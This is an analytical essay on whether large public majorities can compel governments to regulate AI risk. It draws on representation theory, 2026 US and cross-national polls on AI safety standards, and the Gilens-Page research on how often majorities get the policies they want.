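# Could a Supermajority of Voters Compel a Government to Act on AI Risk?

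## What would it mean for voters to compel a government?

In a representative democracy, citizens elect lawmakers, who can then make laws without asking voters again until the next election. This comes under strain when a large majority wants a change and the law stays the same. The risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is one such case. Polls in 2026 show that large majorities in the United States and elsewhere want government control of it, but national law has lagged behind. Here, "AI risk" means the chance of serious harm from advanced AI, anything from large-scale misuse to systems that escape human control. A "supermajority" means about two thirds of voters, or more, on one side of a question.

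Legally, most elected representatives are free to ignore such a majority. The constitutions of Germany, France, Italy and Spain prohibit binding instructions to members of parliament, according to the *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Recall, a popular vote to dismiss a representative mid-term, is rare at national level. Britain has had a version since 2015, but it applies only after a prison sentence, a suspension from the House of Commons of at least ten sitting days, or a conviction for false expenses claims, and even then 10% of constituents must petition for it. Constituents therefore could not use it against an MP for opposing an AI bill, even if nine in ten of them wanted the bill.

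Burke gave the classic defence of this freedom in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774. He told the voters who had elected him: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He said their wishes should carry great weight with him, but lawmaking is a matter of reason, and it makes no sense for one set of men to deliberate and another, three hundred miles away, to decide. This is the trustee view of representation. On the rival delegate view, a representative "must vote as a majority of his constituents would", in the words of the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, takes this to be the view that many empirical researchers have in mind.

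A legislator who thinks the public has not understood AI has some grounds for quoting Burke. But Burke's speech defends representatives who have heard the debate. It does little to justify a legislature that never holds one, or a member who defers to donors instead of voters. The speech is also an argument about what representatives ought to do, and voters may be able to make them do something else.

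### Four kinds of compulsion

In the strictest sense, voters compel a government through a binding popular vote, which takes the decision away from their representatives. Twenty-three US states let citizens challenge a new state law by referendum. In California, petitioners have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor (546,651 signatures as of 2024). Voters repealed 15 of the 33 challenged laws that Matsusaka studied. But this kind of referendum can only strike down a law that a legislature has already passed, so it doesn't help people who want a law where none exists. They need an initiative, a proposal that citizens put on the ballot themselves. The United States has neither referendums nor initiatives at the national level.

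Voters can also remove a representative at the next election, which the Venice Commission describes as the main mechanism of political accountability. Burke, for example, acted against his Bristol constituents' wishes, notably on Irish trade, and by 1780 they were too discontented to re-elect him, so he withdrew. He then accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and stayed in the Commons until 1794. Bristol's voters got a new member, but this did not remove Burke from Parliament or by itself undo any vote he had cast.

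Fear of being voted out may influence governments more than actual defeats do. A leader who expects to lose votes over an issue can give way early and avoid defeat. This makes the effect hard to study, because an absence of defeats over an issue could mean either that politicians gave way in time or that voters did not care about it.

In the loosest sense, compelling a government means using protests, hostile coverage, and angry constituent meetings to make inaction more politically damaging, without determining the outcome. A leader under this pressure might pass a law, offer a smaller concession, or put up with it. Calling this compulsion is a stretch, although it can tip a close decision. Because Americans have no binding national referendum, whether voters can compel Congress depends mostly on whether they can remove members or make them fear removal, with pressure as the fallback.

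### Following opinion and matching it

Judging whether voters compelled a law requires distinguishing responsiveness from congruence. Policy is responsive when it changes because public opinion changed. For example, a legislature that had refused to require licences for AI developers might start requiring them because public support for licensing rose. Policy is congruent when it matches what the majority wants, whatever the cause. A licensing law that most voters liked would be congruent even if the developers themselves had asked for it.

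A government can respond to changes in public opinion and still not have the policy its citizens want. Matsusaka imagines two places that each have a minimum wage of $11. In the first, citizens used to want $10 and now want $11, and the government does nothing. In the second, citizens used to want $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. The first government has not responded at all, but its minimum wage is exactly what citizens want. The second has raised the wage by the same dollar that opinion rose, but its minimum wage is $3 higher than citizens want.

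Researchers estimate responsiveness as the slope β in the equation Y = α + βY* + e, where Y is what a legislator or government did, Y* is what the public wanted, and e covers everything else. For a yes-or-no vote, congruence is 1 if Y equals Y* and 0 if it does not. The two measures can diverge in real cases. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) examined 39 policies across the US states and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but congruent with the majority only half the time.

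Matsusaka argues that congruence is the better guide to how well people are represented, and he seems right. But compulsion is a causal claim, so a match between law and opinion cannot establish it. The slope β cannot establish it by itself either, because it is only a correlation. For example, a serious AI accident could alarm voters and ministers at the same time, and the law that followed would look like obedience to the polls even if no minister had seen them.

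### The median voter

The best-known argument that leaders will voluntarily follow the majority is in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), by the economist Anthony Downs. He assumed that politicians want office for its income, prestige and power, and that parties therefore "formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes".

In Downs's model, voters are spread along a scale from left to right. For AI risk, the scale could run from 0, meaning no regulation, to 100, meaning a complete halt to development. Each voter has a favourite point on the scale and votes for the party nearer to it. If Party A starts at 25 and Party B at 75, the electorate divides at 50. If A then moves to 45, the dividing line shifts to 60. A gains the voters between 50 and 60 and keeps those below 50, because it is still the nearer party to them. B has the same reason to move inward. Both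 parties stop at the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, because a party that moved away would give its rival a majority. Downs accepted that some voters at the extremes might stay at home once the parties looked alike, but as long as most voters are near the middle, a party gains more votes there than it loses at the extremes.

This would help a supermajority, up to a point. If two thirds of voters want stricter rules than the present ones, the median voter is among them, and the polls would have to be wrong by about 17 percentage points to change that. But up to half of all voters, or three quarters of the supermajority, may want stricter rules than the median voter does. Even if the parties competed exactly as Downs described, most of the people who asked for action could get less than they wanted.

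*Downs and Two-Party Convergence* (Grofman 2004) lists fifteen assumptions behind the standard version of the result and concludes that if any of them fails, the parties will usually stay some distance apart. Several of these assumptions look doubtful for AI risk.

The assumption of a single issue is unrealistic because voters choose between bundles of policies. Their choice depends on each issue's salience, the weight they give it compared with other issues when they judge politicians. Someone who wants AI developers licensed but votes on the price of groceries gives AI low salience. Suppose 70% of voters favour a law, but only 2% of the electorate would switch parties to get it, while 4% would switch to stop it. A party that cares only about votes would then side with the minority. Downs himself recognised that people with an intense interest in a policy are more likely to base their votes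 on it alone, so a rational government pays them more attention. This fits the evidence from the US states, where policy is more likely to follow and match opinion on salient issues, according to the earlier research described in *Democratic deficit on salient issues*.

Voters must also know what the parties are doing. Downs showed that most will not, because one vote almost never decides an election, so even a little effort to become informed outweighs the expected benefit. It is therefore rational for each voter to stay uninformed, although all of them would be better off if most were well informed. Working out whether an AI bill would do what its sponsors promise takes far more than a little effort. People with money and a stake in the outcome supply voters with the facts that favor their own side, and Downs thought it rational for governments to give these people more than their share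 of influence.

The two parties' freedom to move is also limited. Downs held that a party that abruptly drops its ideology looks unreliable and loses votes. He also held that if voters cluster at the two ends of the scale, the parties will move outward to join them. In the United States, primary elections are a further obstacle because a candidate must first win over the party's own supporters. Grofman describes a model by McGann in which voters are spread evenly along the scale and each party takes the position of its own median supporter. The parties end up a quarter and three quarters of the way along, which is where Downs had them before they started to move.

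Another of Downs's axioms is that the winning party has complete control of the government until the next election. This is roughly true of Britain but badly wrong for the United States. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines a "veto player" as any person or body that must agree before the law can change. The American examples are the president, the House and the Senate, while Britain counts as having a single veto player. In a coalition government, each governing party is also a veto player.

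Suppose that existing law is at 20 on the earlier scale, and that the House prefers 60, the Senate 50 and the president 25. Each will accept any law at least as close to its preferred point as existing law is, so the House accepts anything from 20 to 100, the Senate 20 to 80, and the president only 20 to 30. Unless Congress overrides a veto, the law can move no further than 30, even if the median voter is at 60. If the president prefers 20, it cannot move at all. This tendency of a political system to keep existing policy when a majority wants change is called status quo bias. *Testing Theories of American Politics* gives the status quo bias built into the US system as one reason why even fairly large majorities of Americans who want change generally do not get it. The bias protects existing policy whatever its political direction, and existing policy on AI is mostly an absence of binding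 national rules.

### What counts as acting

Like "compel", "acting on AI risk" can mean several things. It can mean any official response, such as a hearing, a task force or a voluntary agreement with companies. It can mean a binding law that sets duties for developers and penalties for failing to meet them. Or it can mean a law that actually lowers the risk.

Wlezien's *On Policy Responsiveness* distinguishes the decisions a government makes and the policies it carries out from their results. Results follow policy closely where government largely controls what happens, as with access to abortion, but can differ widely from it in areas like the economy. AI risk looks more like the economy, since a government can regulate the developers within its reach and still face danger from systems built elsewhere. AI risk is also harder to observe. Voters notice when prices rise, but a law that halved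 the chance of a catastrophe could look the same for years as one that did nothing. Voters can therefore punish a government that takes no visible action and, with some effort, one that passes no binding law, but they have very little evidence for judging whether a law has made them safer.

### From opinion to enforcement

Before a majority view changes what an AI developer does, it has to get through six stages:

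1. Opinion. People need a view that is reasonably stable and does not flip when a pollster rewords the question.
2. Priority. Enough of them must care about it, compared with everything else, to let it affect how they judge politicians.
3. Perception. Politicians have to notice, and surveys of legislators have repeatedly found them misjudging how many voters support a policy.
4. Agenda. Whoever decides which proposals come to a vote has to bring one forward. That power also shapes the content, because an agenda setter, in Tsebelis's account, picks the version it likes best among those the other veto players will accept.
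5. Votes. Every veto player has to agree.
6. Enforcement. Laws are often general, so officials must write the detailed rules and apply them, usually with interest groups watching more closely than the public.

If each stage independently had an 80% chance of going the majority's way, the majority would win at every stage only about 26% of the time. In practice the chances are linked, mainly through priority, meaning how much voters care about the issue. When they care a great deal, politicians judge public opinion more accurately, agenda setters find it harder to hold back a bill, and veto players have more to lose by refusing. A campaign that already has the support of two thirds of the public therefore probably gains more from making its supporters care than from adding new ones. Priority helps least with enforcement, because enforcement goes on for years after the vote, when most voters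 have turned to something else.

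## Is there a supermajority for action on AI risk, and what does it support?

In the United States, a supermajority wants the government to make AI developers meet safety standards. Several more specific measures have less support. Support for halting development ranges from about a fifth of voters to more than four fifths, depending on how the pollster asks.

Some of the highest numbers come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Given four options for what US companies should do about the pace of development, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their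 safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

The survey followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, but earlier polls suggest that its numbers mostly do not reflect a passing scare. YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September the figure was 64% in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The two pollsters use different panels, which could hide a small change, but a large one would probably show.

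Opinion on regulation looks similar. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), researchers asked 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little and 8% said too much. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September, found that nearly two thirds of voters want government regulation. Navigator is a Democratic-aligned project and Rasmussen has a reputation for leaning Republican, so a sponsor's politics can hardly explain the agreement. But all three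 results are so close to two thirds that, given sampling error, the true figure could be above or below it.

Fewer voters fault the government. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters, conducted over six days ending on 5 October, 57% said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* by the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026). These figures may matter more to whether voters can compel the government to act, because a voter who wants a new law but thinks Congress is taking the matter seriously has little reason to punish anyone.

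### How support changes with the measure

The AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as a nonprofit advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development, has compared the most measures in a single poll. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most questions made respondents choose between two policies. The table shows some of the results alongside Quinnipiac's question on standards.

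| Measure | Alternative | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Oppose | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | AI Policy Institute |
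| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | AI Policy Institute |
| Federal national-security testing | Oppose | 59% | 23% | AI Policy Institute |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |

It is hard to judge support for the ban from a single percentage. The ban would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by more than three to one, but preferred mandatory standards to it by about three to one. Two other questions about much the same idea produced different numbers. In Quinnipiac's four-way question, 30% favored stopping until companies' systems could be evaluated, while 82% of the institute's respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter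 than humans until they can demonstrate control. Someone who thinks such AI is far off could agree with that statement and see no need to stop anything yet. A campaigner could accurately quote 82% and a lobbyist 21%, but the lower numbers are the better guide to a vote in Congress, because a legislature considering a ban would almost always have milder rules as an alternative.

A slowdown has much more support than a halt. People who want development to stop would presumably prefer a slower pace to the present one, so Quinnipiac's two groups add up to 77% for at least slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But a government would need specific measures to slow development, such as a cap on the computing power companies may use or a waiting period before release, and voters might like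 some of these much less than the general idea.

Support for standards falls as the alternative becomes more reasonable. Few voters will defend having no rules, but more than a fifth would accept voluntary review. The choice between standards and voluntary review is also closest to the real dispute. According to 商傳媒, Trump said around the start of October that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements set no consequences for breaking them.

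The evidence on a new regulator is harder to interpret. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But when Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust with the job, only 33% included a new federal agency, while 48% included independent experts from outside both government and the industry. Both results can be right, because people may accept an agency without ranking it among their top three choices. The word "bipartisan" probably also raised support for the agency in the Harris survey.

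Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,840 registered voters in which 43% said AI companies should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 28% said the government and 26% said an independent third party. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Respondents may think of AI companies as they do of carmakers, which are responsible for their cars' brakes but still have to pass inspections.

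### How firm is the opinion?

Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement in a poll, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to agree or disagree with three statements: the one about AI smarter than humans, one saying the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed), and one saying Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI (84%). All three got more support than every forced choice in the same survey. The statements also differ from the forced choices in content, so acquiescence cannot explain the whole gap, but the forced choices are safer evidence.

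An off switch also sounds free, because the institute did not specify how it would work, who would control it or what it would cost. Calling regulation urgent likewise requires no trade-off. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but far fewer voters put AI among their top priorities when they have to choose.

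When a question does mention a downside, respondents may welcome it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% accepted slower development, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them slowing down is a benefit. The same problem affects another Quinnipiac result, in which 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% said the reverse (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC survey, only about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

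Asking voters to risk falling behind China is still a harder test of their support for regulation than asking them to accept delay. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might give up its lead in AI to China. They probably still valued that lead, since most respondents to the firm's March 2025 survey had wanted to keep it. Balara (2025) reported a wider margin in a Fox News poll, with 8 in 10 voters for a careful approach and 2 in 10 for rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, but a "careful" approach is easy to support. The margin was narrower in an earlier AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, in which half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country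 from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China. The lower support is unsurprising, because preventing every country from building such a system is far more ambitious than domestic regulation. The prospect of falling behind China does not seem to eliminate majority support for regulation, but it could well reduce that support below a supermajority.

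None of these questions named a downside that respondents would feel themselves, such as delayed medical treatments. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, the only one of seven areas in which a majority expected a positive effect. An industry campaign against a safety law might persuade more voters by warning about delays to cancer drugs than by warning about China.

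Pollsters can test how an opinion stands up to opposition by giving people the arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. The University of Maryland did this in an earlier survey about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which could attack without human control. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, and 74% to 81% found the arguments for it convincing. Many people must therefore have accepted arguments on both sides, which is acquiescence again. But after considering both sides, 74% backed the treaty.

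Ignorance does not seem to inflate support either. Most of Annenberg's respondents (78%) had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and in the cross-national survey described below, people who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it. But the public lacks settled views on detail. A third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, according to the full results in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

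A sponsor's wording can still make a majority look more lopsided than it is. In the AI Policy Institute's 78% to 8% result, the option with standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, which few people would choose against, while the option without regulation put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Pollsters who aren't campaigning sometimes get lower numbers with plainer questions. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, which is below two thirds in both parties. When Verasight let respondents choose between degrees of regulation, 57% wanted "significant" regulation, 34% some and 9% minimal. A headline could combine the first two groups into 91%, but the 34% who wanted some regulation might be content with something quite modest.

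### Which danger do people have in mind?

People who support "AI regulation" may want protection from unemployment, fraud, noisy data centres or extinction, and a poll question about regulation alone cannot show which. Jobs are the most common worry. In the October Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62% worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future. About 8 in 10 of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers.

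When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Loss of control may still concern a majority, since someone can fear both. The difference matters less for legislation, because misuse and loss of control are both AI risk in the sense used here, and a law requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities could help with both. Such a law would not help a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck.

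Navigator asked people to choose their top two concerns from a list, and 44% chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. But the safety category combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so someone worried only about scams would be counted with someone who feared extinction.

Opposition to data centres is partly separate from concern about AI risk. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 56% of voters supported limiting data centre construction, and 49% of Annenberg's respondents opposed new data centres in their area, with 21% in favour. The AI Policy Institute found some overlap between the two issues. Voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing it without AI rules by 57% to 21%, but support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails. About a fifth of voters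 therefore seem to object to the lack of AI rules rather than to the data centre itself. The guardrails included worker retraining as well as safety requirements, though, so concern about jobs may have changed some of these voters' answers.

### Outside the United States

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and quotas for age, gender and education. They first asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was above the midpoint in every country, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India. Averages do not show what share of people agreed, so these results cannot establish a supermajority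 in any country.

They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. One proposal might promote innovation through national rules that technology companies set for themselves, and the other might promote safety through international rules under government authority. Across all seven countries, safety-first proposals had a 12-point advantage over innovation-first ones, about four times the effect of either of the other two features, so they won roughly 56% of their comparisons. Some of those comparisons were presumably between two safety-first proposals, which pulls the win rate toward 50%, so the rate against innovation-first proposals would be nearer 60%.

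That split is much closer than Quinnipiac's 81% to 14%. The sample includes countries where the preference for safety is weaker, and in China it was not statistically significant. The method also matters, because people had to weigh three features at once, as they would with a real bill, and some gave up safety to get another feature they wanted.

The 2,029 British respondents, along with the Germans and Americans, had some of the strongest preferences for safety. The British also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. Americans agreed on government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. This fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that only 55% of American voters favoured coordinating with allies on standards, while 26% did not. A British government that wanted an international agreement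 would therefore have firmer public backing for it than an American one.

The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, but not frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its results show that people in several countries want safety-focused regulation of AI, but they are only indirect evidence that British or German voters want the models that worry researchers most to be licensed or tested.

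### Where the two-thirds line falls

Excluding undecided voters from the AI Policy Institute's survey raises support for required government review from 65% to 75%, and support for government-led standards from 62% to 72%. Excluding them is reasonable for predicting a referendum, because people without a view may not vote, but less reasonable for judging pressure on a legislator, who has no reason to fear a voter with no opinion.

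A supermajority of Americans clearly supports binding safety standards, even with the undecided included in the total. This support appears in polls with and without an advocacy sponsor, and the margins are wide enough to hold up even if slanted wording and respondents' tendency to agree inflated the results considerably. A supermajority probably also supports mandatory testing before release, but the 71% figure comes from a single poll by an organisation that wants such rules. A supermajority wants AI development to slow down, though no particular way of slowing it has yet reached that level of support. Support for government-led standards and required review is borderline. Support for a halt is far below two thirds when voters can choose standards instead, and support for limits on data centres also falls short.

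This majority has asked for something close to a law requiring developers to pass safety tests before they release their most powerful models, with independent experts checking the results. The polls give much less evidence of how hard voters want the tests to be or what they think should happen to a model that fails, so legislators could write either a strict law or a weak one and claim the same public support for it.

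## How often do large majorities get the policy they want?

In the United States, a large majority that wants a change in federal policy gets it less than half the time. In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority favoured and about 43% of those that 80% of the public favoured.

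Gilens had built the dataset over many years. He and his assistants collected survey questions that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They then searched news reports, government data and congressional records to see whether the change happened within four years of the survey. Most of the changes that happened did so within two years. They left out constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings and changes that the government only partly made.

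Governments also do things that most people don't want, so the 43% should be compared with how often that happens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 cases in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that when majorities of poor, middle-income and affluent respondents all opposed a proposal, it still went through 24% of the time. Compared with that 24%, a narrow majority adds about 6 percentage points to a proposal's chances and an 80% majority adds about 19.

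Majorities get their way much more often when they oppose a change than when they want one. Branham and colleagues found that changes most middle-income respondents opposed failed 75% of the time, while changes most of them favoured succeeded only 38% of the time. Overall, policy matched the middle-income majority 53% of the time, close to the half that Lax and Phillips found in the US states. This status quo bias can help voters as well as frustrate them. For example, people who want Congress to leave state AI laws alone get their way if Congress does nothing.

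### Measuring what interest groups want

Gilens and Page wanted to know whether public opinion itself produced these outcomes, or whether the public sometimes wanted the same things as more powerful people. That required a measure of where interest groups stood. They took the groups on *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists of influential lobbies and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. For each proposal they recorded which groups were strongly or somewhat in favour, and which were strongly or somewhat against. They then calculated:

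Net alignment = ln(SF + 0.5 × WF + 1) − ln(SO + 0.5 × WO + 1)

SF and WF are the numbers of groups strongly and weakly in favour, and SO and WO are the numbers strongly and weakly opposed. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so an eleventh group on one side adds less than a second. Adding 1 keeps the formula defined when a side has no groups.

Suppose eleven business groups take a position on a bill that would make AI developers test their models. Two strongly favour it, two somewhat favour it, five strongly oppose it and two somewhat oppose it. The index is ln 4 − ln 7, or −0.56. If the four supporters had stayed silent, it would be ln 1 − ln 7, or −1.95. If they had joined the strong opponents, it would be ln 1 − ln 11, or −2.40. Moving the four groups from silence to support therefore raises the index about three times as much as moving them from opposition to silence.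 Gilens and Page built this difference into the formula by using logarithms, because diminishing returns seemed likely, but they had not measured whether returns diminish.

With public and affluent opinion evenly divided, they estimated that a proposal had a 16% chance of being adopted if five groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance if five strongly supported it and none opposed it. Based on a straight line through those two points, the testing bill would have about a 27% chance if business were split and an 11% chance if business were united against it.

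Business groups have rarely split over a proposal. Gilens and Page found them on opposite sides of fewer than 5% of the proposals on which at least one took a position. Gilens also treated each industry as one group, so a dispute between two AI companies would probably not have counted as a split.

### How much does public opinion add?

Gilens and Page then estimated how well three measures predicted whether a change happened: support among people at the 50th income percentile, whom they treated as average citizens; support among those at the 90th percentile, whom they called affluent; and the interest-group index. They tested each predictor alone and then all three in a single regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Each predictor is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger coefficient means a stronger link to policy.

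| Predictor | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' support | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens' support | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest-group alignment | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinion of average citizens has a coefficient indistinguishable from zero once the model includes the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, although it looks influential on its own. A proposal's estimated chance of adoption stays near 30% whether a tiny minority or a large majority of average citizens want it. Increasing support among the affluent from one in five to four in five raises that chance from 18% to 45%. Status quo bias affects the powerful too, since proposals with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups were adopted only about 56% of the time.

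The regression has an R-squared of 0.074, so the three predictors together account for about 7% of the variation in outcomes. A low figure is common when the outcome is a yes or no, and it is compatible with large average effects like the jump from 18% to 45%. But someone who knew exactly what the public, the affluent and the lobbies wanted would still predict the outcome of any single bill poorly.

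Average and affluent citizens' levels of support for policies had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' effects on policy. Gilens and Page thought that part of this overlap came from errors common to both measurements, and their correction for these errors lowered the correlation to 0.78.

One critic tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41. In more than 20% of the simulated datasets, the regression still estimated their influence as near zero. Gilens replied that correlation between predictors makes estimates less precise but does not bias them, and that his were precise enough. He also found two faults in the simulation. The critic had turned a continuous outcome into a yes-or-no one, which shrank the true coefficient to about 0.30. The critic had then discarded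 about 95% of the datasets for not resembling the real one closely enough, and the average estimate in the rest was only 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without these two steps, fewer than 1% of the estimates were near zero.

Gilens seems to have won that exchange. The critic discarded datasets to ask what could have produced data like the real ones, but if a world with influential average citizens so rarely produces such data, that is some evidence against it. Gilens's case is weaker on the correction for measurement error. The political scientist Peter Enns shows in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026) that the estimates change considerably with the size of that correction, and he thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly made it too large. Nobody knows the correct size, so their near-zero coefficient for average citizens is much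 less certain than its small standard error (0.08) suggests.

### Democracy by coincidence

Even if average citizens have no influence, they often get what they want because the affluent want it too. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". Enns argued in 2015 that this is why middle-income people do not revolt at the ballot box, since policy suits them about as well as it suits the affluent.

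Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, agreed that the preferences of the middle class and the affluent often align, but argued that getting the policy one wants is different from having influence over it. He also doubted that the middle class got what it wanted often enough to be satisfied, since the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. Giving middle-income people the same success rate on those policies would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades, or 1.1% of all the proposals.

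Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. Enns's point is reassuring about how people fare, but it does little to show that voters can compel a government, since a majority that wins only because richer people agree with it has not compelled the government.

Branham and colleagues found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people were on the same side of 1,594 of 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a split of 53% to 47% that could easily be chance. However, the affluent had an edge in getting proposals adopted. Proposals that only they favoured were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle-income group favoured.

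This is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that when most citizens disagree with economic elites, they generally lose. Much of the explanation lies in cases where majorities of both groups agreed. When both majorities favoured a proposal, it went through 44% of the time if the affluent favoured it more strongly and 35% if the middle-income group did. When both opposed it, it went through 17% of the time if the affluent opposed it more strongly and 28% if the middle-income group did. The regression counts these differences in enthusiasm as evidence of influence, and perhaps they are, but they don't show the rich overruling everyone else.

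Conflict over AI rules is more likely to be between the AI companies and most other people than between income groups. If the usual pattern holds, a measure that three quarters of the public favours probably has majority support among the affluent too. That support helps, but proposals with majorities in all three income groups were still adopted only 40% of the time.

### A statistical trap

In earlier work, Gilens tried to get around the overlap between income groups by setting aside the policies on which they agreed. He kept 723 on which support among the poor (the 10th percentile) and the affluent differed by more than 10 points. Among these, support from the affluent was clearly linked to adoption (a coefficient of 0.46), while support from the poor was not (0.02). Other researchers copied this method, but Enns shows that it can give the same result when both groups have equal influence.

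The reason is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Imagine four policies. The affluent favor two of them more than the poor do. These two have 20% and 40% support among the poor, and their chances of adoption are 35% and 45%. The poor favor the other two more than the affluent do. These have 60% and 80% support among the poor, and their chances of adoption are 30% and 40%. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor is 10 points more likely to be adopted. Yet the best-fitting line through all four policies is flat, and a researcher who saw only that line would conclude that the poor had no influence.

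Gilens's data follow a similar pattern. At any given level of support, policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to be adopted. Keeping only the policies with a large gap in support makes the distortion worse, because the policies the affluent prefer then tend to have low support among the poor, while those the poor prefer tend to have high support among them. Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the two groups had equal influence and applied Gilens's method to them. The typical coefficients were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found. When Enns adjusted the real data for which group supported each policy more, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31.

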